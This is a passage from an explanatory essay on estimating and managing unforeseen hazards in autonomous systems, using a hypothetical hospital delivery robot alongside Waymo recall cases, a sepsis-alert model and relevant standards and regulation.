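The staff could sort the same 2,000 interruptions in several ways, with very different results:

| How the staff sort the interruptions | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what the robot did, such as wait or turn back | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| By cause | 240 | 60 | 3% |
| By cause, place and time of day | 1,100 | 700 | 35% |
| By every recorded detail | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |

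All four calculations are correct answers to different questions. In the last row, every event is unique, so the next one is certain to be new. In the first row, the staff have hidden any differences between causes.

Two events should share a category only if a design that handles one would also handle the other. A parked bed and a parked trolley may belong together, but the bed and a clear glass screen don't, because the robot's scanner can detect only the bed. The staff should choose the categories before they count. Otherwise, they could reduce the estimate to almost nothing by moving rare causes into "other obstacle".

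### Blind-spot mass

A cause that has appeared once is no longer unseen, but one example may be too few for training or testing the robot. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea of unseen mass. They set a threshold, *τ*, and add up the probabilities of all kinds with fewer observations than that:

*B*(*τ*) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over every kind *x* seen fewer than *τ* times

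With a threshold of 1, the blind-spot mass is the unseen mass. A higher threshold also includes kinds that are in the data but rare.

They use this to divide a program's accuracy into two parts. Suppose the blind-spot mass is 20%, and the program is right 98% of the time on well-covered kinds and 70% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70%, or 92.4%. Even perfect performance on the well-covered kinds would raise overall accuracy only to 94%, so the developers would do better to collect more examples of the rare ones.

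Pal and colleagues report that 94.9% of the probability was below a threshold of five in each of two unrelated datasets. One held 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, and the other held 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

A simpler explanation for the two matching 0.949 figures is that the researchers divided small samples into many categories. In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so many possible diagnoses. The wrist recordings covered only 12 activities, with an average of 140 recordings each, far above the threshold of five. The researchers reached 95% by also dividing them finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.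 In another set of motion data, adding tilt and then intensity raised the number of categories from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass increased. The match therefore depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide the data.

A more basic weakness is that the paper's methods section describes a calculation from observed frequencies, although its abstract describes a Good-Turing estimate. A kind that makes up four out of 2,000 observations gets a probability of 0.2%, and a kind that hasn't appeared gets zero. With a threshold of 1, this calculation always gives a blind-spot mass of zero, however much remains undiscovered. The reported 95% therefore consists entirely of kinds that were already in the data.

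Good-Turing estimation can correct this. It puts the total probability of all kinds seen *r* times at:

(*r* + 1) × number of kinds seen *r* + 1 times / *n*

Suppose the robot's log has 60 causes seen once and 30 seen twice, and the threshold is 2. Observed frequencies give a blind-spot mass of 60 / 2,000, or 3%. Good-Turing estimation gives 3% for the unseen causes and another 3% (2 × 30 / 2,000) for those seen once, for a total of 6%.

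Despite these problems, a threshold can help a team decide which data to collect. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each kind of event by the harm it could cause. In their example, forward falls get more weight than climbing stairs, even though they appear less often in the data. A hospital could use such weights to choose which rare events to stage in a corridor.

### Heavy tails

A team that keeps finding and fixing problems may expect the system to become steadily safer. Whether it does depends on how many kinds of problem share the risk. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. A surprise is an event that belongs to no kind the developers had identified. The developers drive each car for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they find:

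| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprising events in the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds found and fixed | Probably all | About 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises afterwards | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

For the second car, the developers have fixed 1,000 problems, but 99% of the kinds of problem remain. The rate of surprises falls from 1 to 0.99 per million miles, so the average distance between them rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. This is called a heavy tail, in which very many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the total.

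The developers can distinguish the cars by counting the kinds of event that appeared only once, but not by counting all the events, because both tests produce about the same number. If a car has 100 possible kinds of event, almost certainly none would appear only once. If it has 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 events would be the only one of their kind, so Good-Turing estimation gives an unseen mass of 99%, which is the share of future surprises that the developers' fixes won't prevent.

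Real risks may well be a mixture of common and rare kinds. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and the other half from 50,000 very rare ones. After the first billion miles, the developers have fixed the common kinds, and the distance between surprises has doubled to about 2.02 million miles. After another billion, it is only about 2.04 million. Anyone who extended the early trend would greatly overestimate the later improvement. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* similarly argues that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by repeatedly driving, finding failures and fixing them.

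Koopman's numbers are illustrative, not measured, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. The comparison also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. If 50,000 strange objects are dangerous for the same reason, such as hiding the floor from the robot's sensor, one design change could deal with most of them. This is the main reason to search for broken assumptions instead of individual events. Developers should check whether a fix also works for surprises they didn't use to design it.

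### Surprise rates as a reason to stop

A simpler measure is how often surprises occur. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* compares this to a long-standing practice in software engineering, in which testers count the bugs they find each week and release the program when the count is low enough. For a self-driving car, the team investigates each odd incident. It is an ordinary defect if the developers knew what the car should do but programmed it wrongly, and a surprise if their description of the surroundings or requirements left something out.

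If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about that often after release. If none has occurred in 1,000 hours, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit on the rate of surprises of about three per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. A rising rate may mean that an update has made the software worse or that the surroundings have changed.

But a team records only the surprises it notices. If the hospital's reviewers notice one surprise in ten, a true rate of one a day will look like one every ten days. At that detection rate, 1,000 hours without a recorded surprise puts the upper limit on the true rate at three per 100 hours, not three per 1,000. The recorded rate will also fall if the reviewers get tired, watch less video or start ignoring incidents that did no harm, and a manager who sees only the graph could mistake the fall for progress.

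Poor detection can distort a Good-Turing estimate too. A reviewer may recognise the fifth parked bed but record the only marching band as "corridor busy". This leaves the band out of the count of causes seen once, which lowers the estimated unseen mass.

The hospital can measure how well its reviewers detect surprises by staging some without telling them. If colleagues stage 20 odd events and the reviewers report 12, the detection rate is about 60%, and dividing the recorded surprise rate by 0.6 gives an estimate of the true rate. The true rate may be higher still, because people tend to stage events that are easy to notice. Publishing the hours of video reviewed beside the number of surprises would also help.

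The team should choose its stopping rule before testing starts. If surprises occur at random, once a month on average, each month has a 37% chance of passing without one. A team that stops after its first month without a surprise therefore has a 99.6% chance of stopping within a year, even if the system never improves. A better rule would set a fixed test period, a maximum surprise rate and a minimum detection rate, and restart the period after any change that could affect safety.

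A low surprise rate doesn't show how bad the next surprise will be. One surprise a month may be acceptable if the robot usually stops in a safe place and calls the operator, but not if it sometimes keeps moving with somebody caught underneath.

### What ISO 21448 requires

Developers who follow ISO 21448 must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it. They must also test a representative set of the possible scenarios and, before release, define how they will monitor the system in use.

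The standard's example for automatic emergency braking uses the zero-failure rule. The developers first divide the distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. The system must not brake without cause more often than those collisions occur, so the developers then calculate how far they must drive without any needless braking to show that it meets this limit.

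ISO doesn't specify a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%, which requires only about 1.1/*p* trials instead of 3/*p*. For the robot, the test would shrink from 300,000 deliveries to about 111,000, but a robot exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. Raising the confidence from 67% to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times longer. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would be right for a starting level of 63%.)

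Putze and colleagues point out that the main clauses of ISO 21448 don't require any figures, so developers may assess every risk qualitatively. One manufacturer could therefore comply after a long statistical test and another with an argument from expert judgement. Regulators still use the standard. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires assessors to be competent in it, and German rules for driverless vehicles accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

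### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds.

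These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in eight categories, but didn't change the risk-management duties themselves. High-risk systems built into products regulated by other EU laws have until August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

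The estimated unseen mass doesn't show whether the developers missed a reasonably foreseeable hazard. A log with an estimate of 0.1% may still omit a hazard they should have foreseen, such as a magnetic scanner shown on the hospital's own building plans. An estimate of 10% wouldn't prove that they had overlooked anything foreseeable, because the missing causes might all be obscure. To defend their search, the developers would also need records of whom they consulted, which assumptions they questioned and why they dismissed particular hazards. If they ignored a porter's warning about the east lift, they could hardly call an accident there unforeseeable.

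## Learning from what preparation missed

Some hazards will appear only once the system is in use, however low the estimate of undiscovered hazards was. Developers can learn from each one about their analysis as well as the system, because either a step in their preparation missed a hazard it could have found, or no step could have found it.

Suppose the hospital robot is in its first December. Staff hang foil tinsel from a corridor ceiling, and a strip dangles at the height of the robot's laser scanner. The robot treats it as a wall and waits, and a box of insulin arrives 50 minutes late. A porter pulls the tinsel down and nobody is hurt. The team should still review the event as carefully as it would an injury. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a dangerous event that happens to do no harm is still a safety problem, because luck can't be relied on to prevent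 harm as a fleet grows.

### A procedure for the review

1. Save the evidence before anybody explains it, including sensor logs, the software version, messages to the operator and what people nearby remember.
2. Write down what happened in order, with what the robot's process model contained at each moment.
3. Decide which kind of unknown it was: an untried value, an untried combination or a missing factor. If the team already knew of the hazard, find out why the precaution failed.
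4. Search the old documents for the earliest step that could have raised it.
5. Check that conclusion for hindsight.
6. Revise the analysis as well as the software. Ask which assumption broke, and where else the design relies on it.
7. Write down what would show that the fix has failed, and who will look for it.

The fourth step might lead to one of these findings:

| What the old documents show | What to revise |
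|---|---|
| The condition appears nowhere | The description of the surroundings |
| The condition is there, but nobody asked what it could do | The HAZOP or STPA study |
| The team judged the hazard "not credible" | The reason for that judgement, and others that rest on it |
| The hazard is there, but no test covered it | The test scenarios |
| The robot passed the test | The simulator, or the range of values tested |

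The robot's list of assumptions included "The sensors can detect anything in the corridor" but not the reverse, that anything the sensors detect is solid. The HAZOP record did describe a half-deflated balloon that kept the robot out of the lift, but the team had considered this cause for only one function. A better revision than adding "tinsel" to a list is to take every cause in the record and ask what it would do to each of the robot's other functions.

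### Guarding against hindsight

After tinsel has delayed the insulin, it seems like an obvious problem. To find out whether it was obvious beforehand, the hospital can give the old documents to, say, five people who haven't heard about the event and have them work separately. They should analyse several functions, so that the choice of function doesn't give the answer away. If four of them list an obstacle that isn't solid, the original team probably searched badly. If only one does, a second team might have helped. If nobody does, the procedure needs a new prompt.

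The length of their lists also matters, because someone who names tinsel among 400 other hazards has shown that the method could find it, but not that a team would have acted on it. A language model can serve as an extra analyst only if its training data ends before the event, which rules out most models for any well-known accident.

Warnings that somebody published before the event are better evidence than any reconstruction. One exists for the San Francisco power cut described below.

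### School buses

Waymo has to explain its recalls in filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Most of these recalls change the software or where the cars may drive. The filings are the company's own account, but they include dates and causes that outsiders rarely see.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that when the two interacted, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

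This was an untried combination of familiar things. A stopped school bus is easy to foresee on an American road, so a team given only the earlier documents would almost certainly have listed it. The gap was more likely in testing the new predictions together with the old feature. Adaptive stress testing of the new version against the old one could have exposed the problem.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after a single reported event. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar events had probably already happened. Austin's school district later reported 19 of them.

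Waymo sent out a corrective update between 5 and 17 November, but its cars kept passing school buses. Five of Austin's 19 cases came after Waymo's 5 November letter about the update, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain a case on 12 January 2026. In the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

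The fix dealt with one cause, but another brought the hazard back. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy had been adequate for 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but violations that nobody caught would not have led to citations.

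### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

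The missing factor was the number of cars requesting help at the same time. In a 2024 warning, Koopman and Widen described robotaxis stranded by an overloaded phone network and asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. They didn't predict the backlog of requests, but a team that took their question seriously would have had a good chance of anticipating it.

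Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo planned an update to make its cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. Only another large power cut can fully test these changes. The update would also give people fewer chances to correct the cars, because the cars would request human input less often.

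### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. The car's response was inadequate, even though flooding was a known hazard and the sensors worked. A HAZOP team could have found the problem by applying the guide word "less" to "The car slows down for water".

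Waymo's interim remedy, from the same day, was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrows the operational design domain without changing how the cars respond to a flood. On 18 November Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The recall may not have covered these city streets, but the cars still had trouble with flooding. Five days later Waymo stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived.

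### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway closures are the clearest case of a fix that failed. The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones mainly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
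| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and resumed service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events | Waymo changed the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

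The day after the Highway 101 closure, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave both incidents as reasons for its order and stressed that they followed earlier corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It still had no final remedy at the end of November.

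In April the problem may have been an untried combination of signs, cones and traffic. By October it was known. Under ISO 21448, the scenario was in area 2 (known and hazardous), and the developers had failed to move it to area 1 (known and not hazardous). A team in that position needs a better test of its fix more than another brainstorming session.

The filing from the summer gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it. The second cause resembles the original school-bus defect, in which keeping out of a bus's way outranked staying stopped. In both cases one reasonable rule overrode another, so a reviewer could ask of every safety rule in the design which other rule could outrank it, and when. For the robot, "keep doorways clear" might outrank "don't reverse towards people".

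### Misses and the overall crash rate

These misses don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The misses were also rare. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the original school-bus defect over about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same stopped bus.

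But the crash rate is no reason to dismiss the misses either, because it is an average over all driving, and stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes make up very little of that. The analysis also ended in June, before any of the autumn events. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane events from October and November, but with so few events, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 24% per event (the 95% upper bound under the zero-failure rule). The people at risk would be road workers standing in the lane.

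### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

Many American hospitals have used a program from the software company Epic to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched it off in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms after Covid-19 changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the patients who remained were sicker.

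The virus was new, so no team in 2019 could have listed it. But it broke an ordinary assumption, that next year's patients would resemble last year's. A team that asked how this assumption could fail might have thought of a severe flu season and decided to monitor the share of patients with alerts. Switching the program off stopped the false alarms without fixing the program, and it also stopped any useful warnings.

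The program also had a fault that was harder to notice. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against Michigan admissions from before the pandemic. It had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Nurses notice too many alarms, but when the program misses a patient, there is no alarm to prompt a report. A hospital that reviews only reported surprises would miss this kind of failure, so it should also check a sample of ordinary cases against what the system did.

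### Surprises that strike a whole fleet

The pandemic affected 24 hospitals within weeks, and the power cut affected Waymo's cars within minutes. Machines in a fleet share software, surroundings and the people who help them, so one event can affect all of them at once.

A made-up example shows why testing one car wouldn't reveal the problem. A company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, who each take a minute to answer a request. Normally each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes. That makes ten requests a minute, so half the assistants are free. During a power cut, each moving car asks once every 25 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute at first, but the assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until about 500 cars are stopped, when the 500 still moving make 20 requests a minute and the assistants can keep up. Each stopped car waits about 25 minutes. A single car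 tested at a dark junction would have had its answer within a minute every time.

The actual situation could be worse, because stopped cars cause congestion. An article from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) reports that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. Somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The trigger was different, but again a delay that one car could have handled became serious when it affected many cars at once.

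Shared events also weaken statistical evidence. A thousand cars that each drive a mile through the same storm don't provide a thousand independent trials.

The hospital can test for this by disconnecting the wireless network while all ten robots are out, with staff standing by, and timing how long the last robot waits. It can also install each update on one robot first, so that a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release would affect one machine instead of ten.

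### Koopman's case for remote help

Koopman thinks developers will never catch every rare case, because there are so many kinds of them, the world keeps changing, and ordinary things can combine in ways that change their meaning. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign is a pedestrian, but a person holding up the same sign on a loose pole is directing traffic. Retraining may also fail. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses, and that it didn't work.

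He concludes that, outside very restricted conditions, robotaxis aren't currently viable without remote assistants, and that the assistants are therefore part of the safety system. Four things have to go right, and the cases show how each can go wrong:

| Requirement | A failure |
|---|---|
| The car knows when to ask | A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it |
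| The assistant understands the situation | Cruise's assistants received a video that left out the dragging |
| The assistant has the time and the controls to help | Requests piled up during the power cut |
| The assistant doesn't make a dangerous mistake | The assistant in January 2026 answered "No" about the school bus |

Koopman says every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. That is less informative than it sounds, because any mistake a car makes without asking counts as a failure to ask. The list is more useful for deciding what to test.

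The companies describe a smaller role for remote help. Waymo said in its account of the power cut that a car can handle a dark signal by itself and "may occasionally" request a check. Koopman objects to such descriptions, arguing that the assistants' decisions are essential, not optional advice. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees with Koopman that collecting every rare case doesn't work. But Olson told Tech Brew that the answer is a car that can reason through new situations, as a 16-year-old can after a few hours of driving lessons.

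Better reasoning should reduce requests for help, making a backlog less likely. But cars would still need help unless they also knew when their reasoning was wrong. Companies could publish useful evidence on how often their cars ask for help and how many incidents involve a car that never asked. Until they do, Koopman's position seems safer to design for, because if he is wrong, a company will only have paid for some idle assistants.

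### Responses that need no prediction

A system can also have general rules for situations it doesn't understand. Marron and colleagues suggest writing these rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", and defining the terms separately for each machine. For a car on a highway, "slow down" means reducing speed, while a factory vehicle can stop. For the hospital robot, "cannot understand" might mean that its camera and scanner disagree for more than a second, or that the same manoeuvre has failed twice.

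Slowing down mainly gives the machine time, so the rule has to specify what the machine does next. The car in the April flood slowed and then drove into the water. The robot could use the time to probe. Marron and colleagues describe a factory vehicle that finds a large object in its path, looks up similar images, and prods the object gently to learn whether it is an empty box. Probing may require sensors or a robotic arm that the machine's normal job doesn't, so designers have to decide early whether to include them. If probing fails, the machine asks for help, so its designers must decide beforehand whom it asks and what information it sends.

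Each of these responses is a command, and it can be unsafe in some contexts like any other:

| Response | What the robot does | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drops to 0.3 metres per second | Someone is pushing a bed close behind it |
| Probe | Touches the hanging tinsel with its bumper | The "tinsel" is a patient's drip line |
| Ask for help | Sends the operator a question and the last 30 seconds of video | All ten robots ask at once |
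| Try another way | Changes route after two failed attempts | The other route crosses an isolation ward |
| Let others help | Shows a phone number and a switch that frees its wheels | A visitor parks it in front of a fire exit |

Marron and colleagues compiled their principles from discussions with scientists and professionals. Their principle of copying others shows why such principles need testing. They describe a car in an empty lane beside a long queue, and recommend that it join the queue because its lane is probably blocked. That rule might have kept some of Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. But on 12 January, a car that copied the drivers around it would have passed the school bus without asking anyone. A safer version would copy other people only when they are being more cautious. The robot would wait if the people ahead had stopped at a door, but it wouldn't go through just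 because other people did.
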